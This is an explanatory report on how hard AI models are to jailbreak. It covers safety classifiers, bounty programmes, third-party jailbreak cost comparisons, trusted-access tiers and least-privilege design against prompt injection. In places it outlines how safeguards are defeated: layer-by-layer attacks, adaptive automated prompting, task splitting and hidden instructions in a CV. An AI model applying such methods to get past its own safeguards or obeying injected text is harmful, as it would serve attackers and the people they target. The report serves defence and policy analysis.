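Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, that it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. Eighteen days earlier, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company had made a more limited claim. It suspected that perfect resistance was "not currently possible for any model provider", and thought it likely that someone would eventually find universal jailbreaks. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June. Anthropic compares jailbreaks to software vulnerabilities, which every program has, but adds that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

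Anthropic offered no proof, and it had a stake in the question because the US government had just made it suspend Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak. The company was arguing that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a model. Still, OpenAI takes a similar view of universal jailbreaks, and the record of broken defences supports both companies.

Zou and colleagues made the best case that models can be robustly defended in 2024, in reply to what they called a growing concern that robust defences might be unattainable. They argued that a defender can cover the harmful outputs, which are a much better defined set than the prompts, without foreseeing every prompt. They also argued that an attacker has to keep control through every step of a long answer, whereas fooling an image classifier takes only one wrong label. Tests with images gave them some supporting evidence. Circuit breakers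 cut an image-reading model's compliance with harmful requests by 84% under a strong attack on the picture. Image classifiers have never withstood this kind of attack without a large loss of accuracy.

Rando and colleagues dispute the premise that harmful outputs are well defined. Harm has no formal definition, and even people find it hard to judge whether dangerous instructions would work. In the circuit-breaker experiments, a model trained on one category of harm resisted other categories mainly to the extent that they resembled it, which suggests the same difficulty.

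The attack by Nasr and colleagues got past circuit breakers every time, which removed most of the evidence for the optimistic view. The argument about outputs could still be right, because a different method might cover them better, but none of the twelve defences in the study both did this and withstood attackers who adapted.

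## How much do classifiers and monitoring raise the cost of an attack?

On the best-defended models, classifiers and monitoring have turned jailbreaking from a few minutes' work with a published trick into a task that takes an expert hours or days. Experts still succeed, and some leading models are still easy to break. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, has published a proof that some prompt will get past any finite set of guardrails. The proof gives no method for finding that prompt, so Vassilev's practical aim is to make the search require more resources than attackers have, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026).

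### How a classifier learns what to block

A safety classifier scores how likely a request or an answer is to be harmful. Anthropic trains its classifiers from a list of permitted and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution. In the chemical weapons example in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.

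The list is too short to train on directly, so a language model without refusal training writes requests of every listed kind and answers to them. Software produces more examples by translating these, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks. The researchers also add ordinary harmless text so that the classifier doesn't learn to block everything that mentions a chemical. They cover a new danger by editing the list and generating new examples.

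A classifier that checks an answer during writing estimates pₜ after each token *t*, the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. The system cuts the answer off as soon as any estimate is too high:

max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ) > threshold

### The threshold and the safety margin

Lowering a classifier's threshold blocks more of the harmful requests, but also more of the harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues set their first prototype to be very cautious, and it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website.

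Anthropic's hacking classifiers for Claude Fable 5 show how a company makes this choice in a live product. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups.

| Group | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit during an authorised security test | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
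| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, or fixing a known flaw | Allow, though some get blocked |

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless and low-risk requests it knowingly blocks. It blocks many more of these requests for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

The margin created by a lower blocking threshold also makes jailbreaks harder. Suppose a classifier gives a harmful request a score of 0.95. An attacker's disguise has to lower that score by 0.35 to get under a threshold of 0.6, but by 0.65 to get under a threshold of 0.3. A weaker disguise may get a borderline request through while dangerous requests stay blocked. Anthropic classifies the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June 2026 as minor ones of this kind.

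Classifiers set with a safety margin also block harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged Fable 5's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, and gave "What is protein?" as an example of a blocked question. Anthropic later adjusted the biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests, while keeping a margin. But it tightened the filters on hacking after Amazon researchers got past them in June, which led to the model's brief suspension. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts routine coding and debugging more often.

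### Thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack their prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The task was to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine contained answers to more than six questions at that level. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained more than five. Many of the best reports exploited the grading instead of the classifiers, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by producing very long answers that gained points from the automatic grader. One apparent universal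 jailbreak resulted from a software fault that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

Partial success matters less if an attacker needs many correct answers in a row. Sharma and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a multi-step project. With ten steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and a real attacker could look up some of the missing steps elsewhere.

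The earlier version of the classifiers, which people spent thousands of hours attacking, refused 44% of traffic, too much for a company to sell. A later version, covering only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and raised computing costs by 23.7%. It cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, but this was measured only in automated tests.

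*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports both kinds of result for a single system. The older classifiers judged the request and the answer separately, and attackers had found disguises that made each look harmless by itself. The newer classifier reads the answer together with the request. Running it on everything would be expensive, so a probe that reads the model's internal activity screens all the traffic and passes on the most suspicious 5.5%. The system then combines the two scores:

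final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four designs. It counts a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Attempts by testers | High-risk jailbreaks found | Traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
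|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is the lower cost. The newest design adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, down from about 24% for the older design, so it is much easier for a company to check every conversation.

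The evidence that the newest design is also harder to break is weaker. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, compared with the 3.7 expected at the older design's rate. If the newest design were no harder to break, and attempts were independent and equally skilled, testers would still find one or fewer about 12% of the time by chance. The one jailbreak took 30 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four jailbreaks that answered every question on the older design.

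Bounty programmes may also miss what better-equipped attackers can do. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. But participants had advantages that a criminal would lack. In the 2025 programme, Sharma and colleagues described the system to participants and told them which answers had passed. Participants could also keep sending blocked requests without risking their accounts.

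Getting past a classifier can also make the model less useful. Two of the disguises that worked on the older classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. That difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

### Defeating the layers one after another

In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues built and attacked an open-source set of layered safeguards. They found that an attacker can defeat the layers one after another.

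Suppose three layers each let through one disguised request in 1,000, and their mistakes are unrelated. An attacker who has to beat all three at once by luck needs about a billion attempts, but one who can work on each layer separately and then combine the results needs about 3,000.

Real attacks fall between these extremes. A disguise that gets a request past one layer may make it harder to get past another, and the attacker needs to know which layer blocked the request. A service can hide this by giving the same refusal every time. Anthropic instead tells users when it has blocked a request to Fable 5, and passes the request to a less capable model. This is fairer to honest users, but it probably gives attackers some useful information.

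### What it costs to break four leading models

Until 2026, most published figures came from companies testing their own safeguards, each using its own methods. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI (2026) ran the same attacks on the main models of four companies. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software chose 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced tester chose the other 500.

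They tested each attack in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. To save money, they tested in three rounds. An attack had to work on at least half of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of another 24, and finally on at least 75% of the domain's full set of 72. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it passed the last round in any domain.

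| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that Grok and Gemini each broke for under $300. These figures are averages, calculated by dividing the cost of the tests by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimate that an attacker who wants one jailbreak for a particular domain, and stops on finding it, would spend $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini, leaving out biology. The Gemini estimate is above $300, but almost anyone could still afford it.

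The $14,000 is a different kind of number, because nobody found a jailbreak whose cost could be measured. If n random attacks all fail, and r is the share of all possible attacks that would work, the largest r that fits the result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 failures, at most about 0.3% of such attacks are likely to work. Timm and colleagues used this limit to calculate a minimum cost. That minimum is the same for both models and in every domain, so it reflects the size of the search more than the strength of either defence. The true cost of this kind of search could be far higher.

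The dollar figures are all for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they include the fees for using the models but not the attacker's time. The researchers did not check whether the answers were correct. Their automatic graders rarely counted a failure as a success (2.3% of the time) but missed 23.6% of real successes. The ranking probably still holds, because the gap between the two pairs of models is so large.

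No attack counted as universal in biology on any of the four models, including Grok and Gemini, but this result needs more caution because the graders missed a third of the successful biology answers in a sample that people had checked. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The test could still detect at least some universal jailbreaks, since expert-chosen combinations produced ten in biology on the older Grok 4.3. They produced none on Grok 4.5, although it did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

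Classifiers probably account for much of the difference between the companies. Without its classifiers, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of OpenAI's adversarial biology prompts, but when FAR.AI attacked the complete service, it found no attack that worked reliably. The comparison is rough because the prompts were different, but it suggests that the service is hard to break because of safeguards other than Sol's own refusals.

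FAR.AI also used its attacks to define a Minimal Standard. A model meets it if none of these known or easily found jailbreaks can reliably get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or hacking. Other companies already use defences that stop these attacks, so a model that fails is behind current practice. The launch post describes passing as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The standard is also useful because strong filters on one model do little to stop an attacker who can break another available model of similar ability for $58.

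### Why government testers still get through

The UK AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking in six hours with a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. FAR.AI tested the same model in the week of 29 June 2026 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain.

The results for GPT-5.6 conflict in the same way. According to the security company Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, OpenAI's system card reports that the institute found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. These jailbreaks worked for long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits, and did not seem to make the model worse at hacking. FAR.AI found no universal hacking jailbreaks in July.

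Both sets of results can be true, mainly because the attackers worked differently. FAR.AI wrote its attacks in advance and did not adjust them to a model's replies. It left out adaptive methods because running them on hundreds of requests would have cost too much, but it acknowledges that they can be especially effective against the strongest models. The institute does adapt its attacks. A New York Times report carried by the Indian Express, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, describes the institute's team using a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until the chatbot complied. Nasr and colleagues found the same difference between fixed and adaptive attacks on published defences.

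The tasks were different too. FAR.AI sent a single message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and judged the model's text response. The institute also tested agents on long tasks, where a filter has more to track and much of the activity looks like ordinary programming.

The institute and FAR.AI may also have attacked different versions of the safeguards. OpenAI says it reproduced and fixed the reported GPT-5.6 attacks before release, while FAR.AI tested the public version. A configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final fixes for GPT-5.5 worked. It is therefore unclear whether the institute's jailbreaks would have worked on the released products. But the institute found a new jailbreak in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, so fixing one evidently left others.

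The two kinds of cost also aren't comparable. If we assume an expert's time is worth $200 an hour, six hours comes to $1,200, far less than $14,000. But the $1,200 leaves out the expert's years of practice and private tools, which most criminals don't have. FAR.AI's result shows what people can do by recombining public techniques, while the institute's shows what a skilled team can do when it concentrates on one model.

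Fixes still help against people who copy a known attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. Companies also search for jailbreaks themselves. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running one chip for 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and planned to keep searching after release.

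### Robustness follows investment

The institute's tests since 2023 show that a company can make its models much harder to break. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team of attackers, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that one model took about ten minutes to break, while another released six months later took more than seven hours. The team broke the earlier model with a public attack it already knew, so part of the gain came from fixing an obvious weakness. Davies calls time a rough measure, and it depends on who is attacking and what they have learned from earlier models.

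A model can resist jailbreaks well in one domain and poorly in another. The team needed about five hours to break one model for a narrow set of biology requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the difference to companies' work on biology in particular. This explains how a model can do very well in its developer's safety report while users post harmful answers from it on release day. The time needed also varies between companies, from 30 minutes to five hours for the latest models.

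More capable models are not automatically much safer. In a contest the institute ran with Gray Swan, scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The large gains came from classifiers and from training aimed at particular harms. Timm and colleagues likewise link the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI.

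According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI and has studied attacks on AI systems for a decade, was pessimistic about defending models against misuse until recently, but this record has changed his mind. Davies is more cautious. By December 2025 his team had broken every model it had tried and had found better attacks each time the defences improved.

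The leaderboard's July results and the institute's tests of GPT-5.6 predate GPT-6 Astra. Astra's own refusals were far better than Sol's on OpenAI's biology prompts, but a fixed set of prompts does not show how many hours an expert would now need to jailbreak Astra.

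## What does it mean to limit trust, and why is it the usual response?

A company that limits trust assumes that a safeguard will sometimes fail and tries to reduce the harm when it does. A bank does this when it caps daily withdrawals from cash machines. A thief with the card and the PIN can still take some money, but can't empty the account. AI companies have a similar reason to limit trust, because anyone who can keep trying will probably get past a safeguard that fails even occasionally. Anthropic and OpenAI now reserve their models' strongest hacking skills for people and organisations they have vetted, though both also keep repairing their safeguards.

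### What can be trusted less

| Object of trust | How to rely on it less |
|---|---|
| The user | Check identity, limit the number of requests, close accounts, keep some abilities for vetted customers |
| The model's refusals | Put filters around the model and send doubtful requests to a weaker one |
| The model's actions | Withhold files, tools and permissions that the task doesn't need |
| A model that someone has altered | Restrict who may fine-tune, and assume that fine-tuning has removed the safeguards |
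| The developer's safety claims | Have outsiders test the model and its safeguards |

Filters are a borderline case of limiting trust. Like refusal training, a filter is meant to stop the attack, and attackers can defeat it in much the same way. It limits trust only in that the company no longer depends on refusals alone.

For altered models, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends restricting access to fine-tuning so that nobody adds dual-use abilities without oversight. OpenAI applied the same caution to its open-weight model gpt-oss by removing the refusals itself and testing the modified model.

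Outside testing lets others rely less on a developer's word. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, examined the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 before and after Anthropic strengthened them in June 2026. Anthropic has since promised the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. However, Anthropic itself reported CAISI's favourable verdict, so readers of that report still depend partly on the company.

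### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Even a low success rate adds up over many attempts. If each jailbreak attempt succeeds with a probability p of 0.5%, 500 independent attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. If better refusal training halves p, the attacker can still reach the same chance with about 1,000 attempts. If one success does harm H, the expected loss over n attempts is H × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ], which approaches H as n grows for any p above zero.

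Now suppose the company also watches for attacks. Each attempt succeeds unnoticed 0.5% of the time, and 20% of the time the company flags it and closes the account. Otherwise nothing happens and the attacker tries again. The chance of succeeding before the account closes is

0.005 / (0.005 + 0.20) ≈ 2.4%

That is a large improvement on 92%, but only if the attacker has just one account. With 30 new accounts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0244)³⁰, or about 52%.

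On average this attacker uses up 41 accounts for each success (0.205 / 0.005). If a new account takes only a free email address, 41 accounts cost almost nothing. If each one needs a convincing false identity at, say, $500, a success costs about $20,000. Halving the success rate or doubling the share of attempts flagged would raise the number of accounts to 81. Identity checks therefore make improvements in refusals and monitoring more valuable, because without the checks an attacker can cancel those improvements by opening more accounts.

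A determined, well-funded attacker still has a good chance of getting past identity checks. To reduce the expected loss from that attacker, the company has to reduce H, the harm a successful attack would cause, for instance by keeping the most dangerous abilities out of the public model.

These figures assume that attempts are independent, but they rarely are. Attackers learn from failures, which raises p, and developers patch known jailbreaks, which lowers it. The figures also assume that the company closes accounts immediately, though it may review them well after the conversation, and that one success is enough to do the harm. If a project needed two separate successes on the same account, the chance would fall to about 0.06%, but a universal jailbreak would make the second success nearly certain after the first.

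The calculation also leaves out honest users. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, a customer who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. A company therefore can't close every account at the first flag. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that suspends the account temporarily, then warns the user, and only then bans them.

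### How delay lowers the risk

Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, propose a way to measure what bans and identity checks add. One team of testers attacks the model, and the developer tells them each time it would have banned them but lets them keep their accounts. A second team finds out how long it takes to get a new account despite the identity checks. Experts then estimate the effect of illegal methods that testers can't use. The developer adds the delays from bans to the first team's results.

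The next step is to ask how many attackers would put up with the delay. Let Q be the number of harmful requests an attacker makes per day on an unguarded model, and E(r) the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. The attacker's chance of success with safeguards, p_after, relates to the chance without them, p_before, by

p_after(r/Q + E(r)) = p_before(r/Q)

Suppose a project takes 100 requests and an attacker makes ten a day. On a model without safeguards, the requests take ten days. If evading safeguards adds 90 days, the attacker needs 100 days to have the same chance of success. Someone willing to spend only a month on the project would give up before then.

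Delay also gives the developer time to respond. In a simulation with example values, the risk passed the developer's limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, and the researchers allowed the developer one month to fix the problem or restrict access. They describe the model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. Delay works poorly when a few requests are enough to do great harm, because the harm may come before the developer can react.

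The model also assumes that attackers are novices with less than $30,000 to spend. Company policies have a similar focus. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), an industry report, finds that these policies generally set no thresholds for help to highly skilled, well-funded attackers, although they may be able to do the most harm. A state intelligence service could easily afford the 41 false identities that would be a serious obstacle for a lone amateur.

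### One model with two levels of access

Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names on 9 June 2026. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong filters on hacking, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5, with the hacking filters lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies in a programme called Project Glasswing.

When Fable's filters flag a request, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Fable 5.2, released in November, still uses Opus 4.8 for hacking requests but Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). *Cyber Safety* describes OpenAI using the same technique to send high-risk hacking traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2.

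The fallback mainly makes false alarms less disruptive. A programmer whose harmless question sets off the filter still gets a competent answer, so the company can block more widely. The fallback doesn't stop a jailbreak that the filter misses, because that request goes to the stronger model as usual. Anthropic relies on making those jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

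### Why the user's identity matters

Better filters can't settle every case, because the same words may come from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may want to fix the flaws or exploit them, and may not own the code.

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) argues that a company should decide such cases using evidence from outside the conversation, since an attacker can invent any explanation inside it. He proposes that the system refuse sensitive questions by default and open each category to users with the right credentials. An identity check might be enough for laboratory protocols, while questions about the surface proteins of viruses might require a biosafety certificate.

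*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still described such proposals as hypothetical. OpenAI began a trusted access pilot for hacking skills in February 2026, and Anthropic started its own verification programme in April. The table gives their main tiers as of late 2026, based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and the help pages for OpenAI's Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it opens up |
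|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming suspected flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
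| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |

OpenAI loosens GPT-6 Astra's refusals only inside organisations it has approved for Red. So although Astra completed 92% of exploit requests under Blue in OpenAI's tests, that figure doesn't describe what an individual with Blue would get.

Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations applying for Red Team Access must confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their testers use. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to serve clients needs a second approval, and if its staff do the work for clients, the clients are not allowed to prompt the model. Some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, are forbidden at every level, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access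 if it sees a violation.

OpenAI keeps Daybreak off by default, even for approved users, so the looser rules apply only to requests that need them. It also bars customers from reselling access or building it into products for others.

A company can also let people benefit from a dangerous ability without giving them control of it. Since August 2026, business customers have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*, users get only certain outputs, such as a flaw or a patch for it.

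### Do companies limit trust instead of fixing the problem?

Developers mostly limit access and work on safeguards at the same time, and the balance changes as safeguards improve. In April 2026, Anthropic released its first Mythos model only to selected organisations, so that they could use it while the company worked on its filters. When it expanded that group in early June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. About a week later, it judged that its new filters were strong enough and released Fable 5 to the public.

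Anthropic responded to the Amazon researchers' jailbreak in June with a new classifier, while the US government restricted access by barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could comply only by suspending both models for everyone.

Anthropic has since made Fable's filters less intrusive. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the newer filters are as robust as the old ones. If so, Anthropic now trusts ordinary users with more because its filters are better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

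OpenAI has done the opposite with its most capable models. Approved Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but they need Red for this on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says it is working to bring looser settings on Astra to Blue users, so this restriction may also be temporary.

Most of the evidence that limiting trust is the usual response comes from these two companies and concerns hacking and biology. The tests Davies reported suggest that companies protect other subjects less thoroughly. Publishers of open-weight models can't vet users, and Moonshot tried to remove some of its model's hacking ability instead.

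The record better supports a narrower claim: when a model could do serious damage and its developer expects some jailbreaks to succeed, the developer usually restricts access to the model's most dangerous abilities while it keeps improving the safeguards.

### Who gets shut out

Access limits most restrict defenders who work alone or for small firms. Neither company accepts applications from individuals for its higher tiers, so an independent tester can't apply for help with developing exploits. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation has to show Anthropic a year of business registration, at least two certified testers, and a recent report or client reference. Reviews for Red Team Access are meant to take two weeks but have been taking longer.

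OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and it has also removed some people's access by mistake. After fixing a technical fault in its verification process, it made them apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

Restricting a model to a few organisations limits its benefits as well as its dangers. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) that an ability held by only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". Attackers can target any organisation without it.

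Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. Large firms can lobby more easily and are more likely to have the certificates and managed devices that the higher tiers require. OpenAI says that no contract or purchase guarantees access, so customers can't simply buy it, but the company still decides who gets it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for open-source security, with which Anthropic has tried to reach smaller defenders.

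Verification does less harm when it applies only to requests that the company would otherwise refuse. As Wybitul points out, a legitimate user can then either accept the refusal, as before, or prove who they are and get an answer. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon.

The burden on users is greater when a company starts asking for credentials before answering questions it used to answer freely. Wybitul estimates that even a rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, but nearly all of those presumably come from a small group of biologists and students, who would bear most of the burden. For those in countries that don't issue the necessary certificates, Wybitul suggests manual approval.

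### Privacy and stolen accounts

Verification links a person's real name to what they ask, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. Monitoring adds to this risk because a company has to keep requests for a while to spot misuse across many of them. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for most customers of its Fable and Mythos models, including businesses whose data was previously deleted immediately.

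Anthropic is testing a compromise with companies including Salesforce and Stripe, in which automated monitoring runs on conversations stored in the customer's own systems. This may satisfy a bank that can't let its records leave its own systems. An independent researcher probably doesn't have such systems and still has to trust Anthropic with the data.

Vetting a user helps little if someone else can log in as them. OpenAI therefore requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key, a small device that an attacker can't copy remotely. Anthropic makes organisations replace the keys their software uses at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 its lowest tier will no longer accept long-lived keys. These measures make access harder to steal, but they don't stop an approved employee from misusing the model.

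Even tightly restricted access may leak. According to a headline on the website VKTR, an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" days after its launch. A headline is weak evidence, but when dozens of organisations can use a model, a security failure at any one of them can expose it.

### Harmless questions and other models

An attacker can also avoid the restricted tiers by splitting a harmful task into questions that look harmless, as Glukhov and colleagues described. Wybitul's system would make this harder by requiring credentials for many of the parts. He concedes that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts that people also need for harmless work, and a company can't restrict those without shutting out many honest users.

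Anthropic monitors for patterns across a customer's requests, so it might notice someone collecting the parts through one account. Detecting this would be much harder if the attacker used several accounts, and no company sees the questions people ask its competitors' models.

Restricting one model also achieves less once other models can do the same things. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that many models with strong hacking skills would soon be widely available, some with open weights, and gave this as a reason to get its own models to defenders first. Since open models are only months behind the leading closed ones, defenders may not have long to find and fix flaws before attackers can use similar abilities without anyone's approval.

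## What should a jailbroken model be able to do inside an application?

Ideally, a jailbroken model can do nothing that the attacker couldn't do without it. A business that builds an application on another company's model can't make the model robust, but it chooses which files, accounts and tools the model can use. Those choices can limit the damage when an attack succeeds. They matter most for prompt injection, where a stranger's text makes a user's assistant act against the user's interests, but they also help when a customer manipulates a shop's chatbot.

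### Least privilege

Security engineers try to give each person and program only the permissions its task requires, a principle called least privilege. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), six cybersecurity agencies from five countries called for applying this principle strictly to AI agents. Their examples of excessive permissions include a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

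In one scenario, a company lets an agent write anywhere in the file system so that it can install security patches. An employee asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs, which it has permission to do but the employee does not. Engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program with more permissions than the person who gets it to act for them.

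Suppose a shop's chatbot can look up any order, and its instructions tell it to show customers only their own. The instructions make a leak less likely, but a customer needs only one wording that gets around them. If the software that fetches orders returns only the logged-in customer's orders, no wording can get the chatbot to reveal anyone else's. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommend this kind of check for customer service chatbots.

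A secret such as a password in the model's instructions is part of the input for every answer, so a jailbreak may get the model to repeat it, perhaps in a code that an output filter can't read. It is safer to keep the password in the software that operates the tool, so that the model can use the tool without receiving the password. Even then, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there.

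### Why the NCSC expects models to stay confusable

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made the general case for limiting permissions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. The attacker types a database command into a web form, and a badly written website pastes it into its own command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text separate from the command so that the database never runs the text.

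Language models have no equivalent, because they predict the next token from everything in the prompt. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden instructions to approve the candidate, nothing in the model's design marks those instructions as data. Developers can label such text, try to detect it, or train the model to ignore it. David C thinks these measures help but may never remove the problem. He describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

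The argument implies that there is no guarantee a model will resist attacks, though attacks on the best models rarely work. But even the 0.5% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan contest comes to about 100 successful attacks, if participants spread their attempts evenly over the models.

David C therefore advises designers to ask what would happen if the attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call. He also passes on a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. With several authors, the model keeps only the permissions they all share:

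permissions = P(user) ∩ P(author 1) ∩ P(author 2) ∩ …

Under this rule, an assistant that has read a stranger's email could do only what the stranger could do, which is little more than send the user another email. Applied this strictly, the rule would stop the assistant from replying to most of its user's mail, so designers have looked for ways to recover some of that usefulness.

### The Rule of Two

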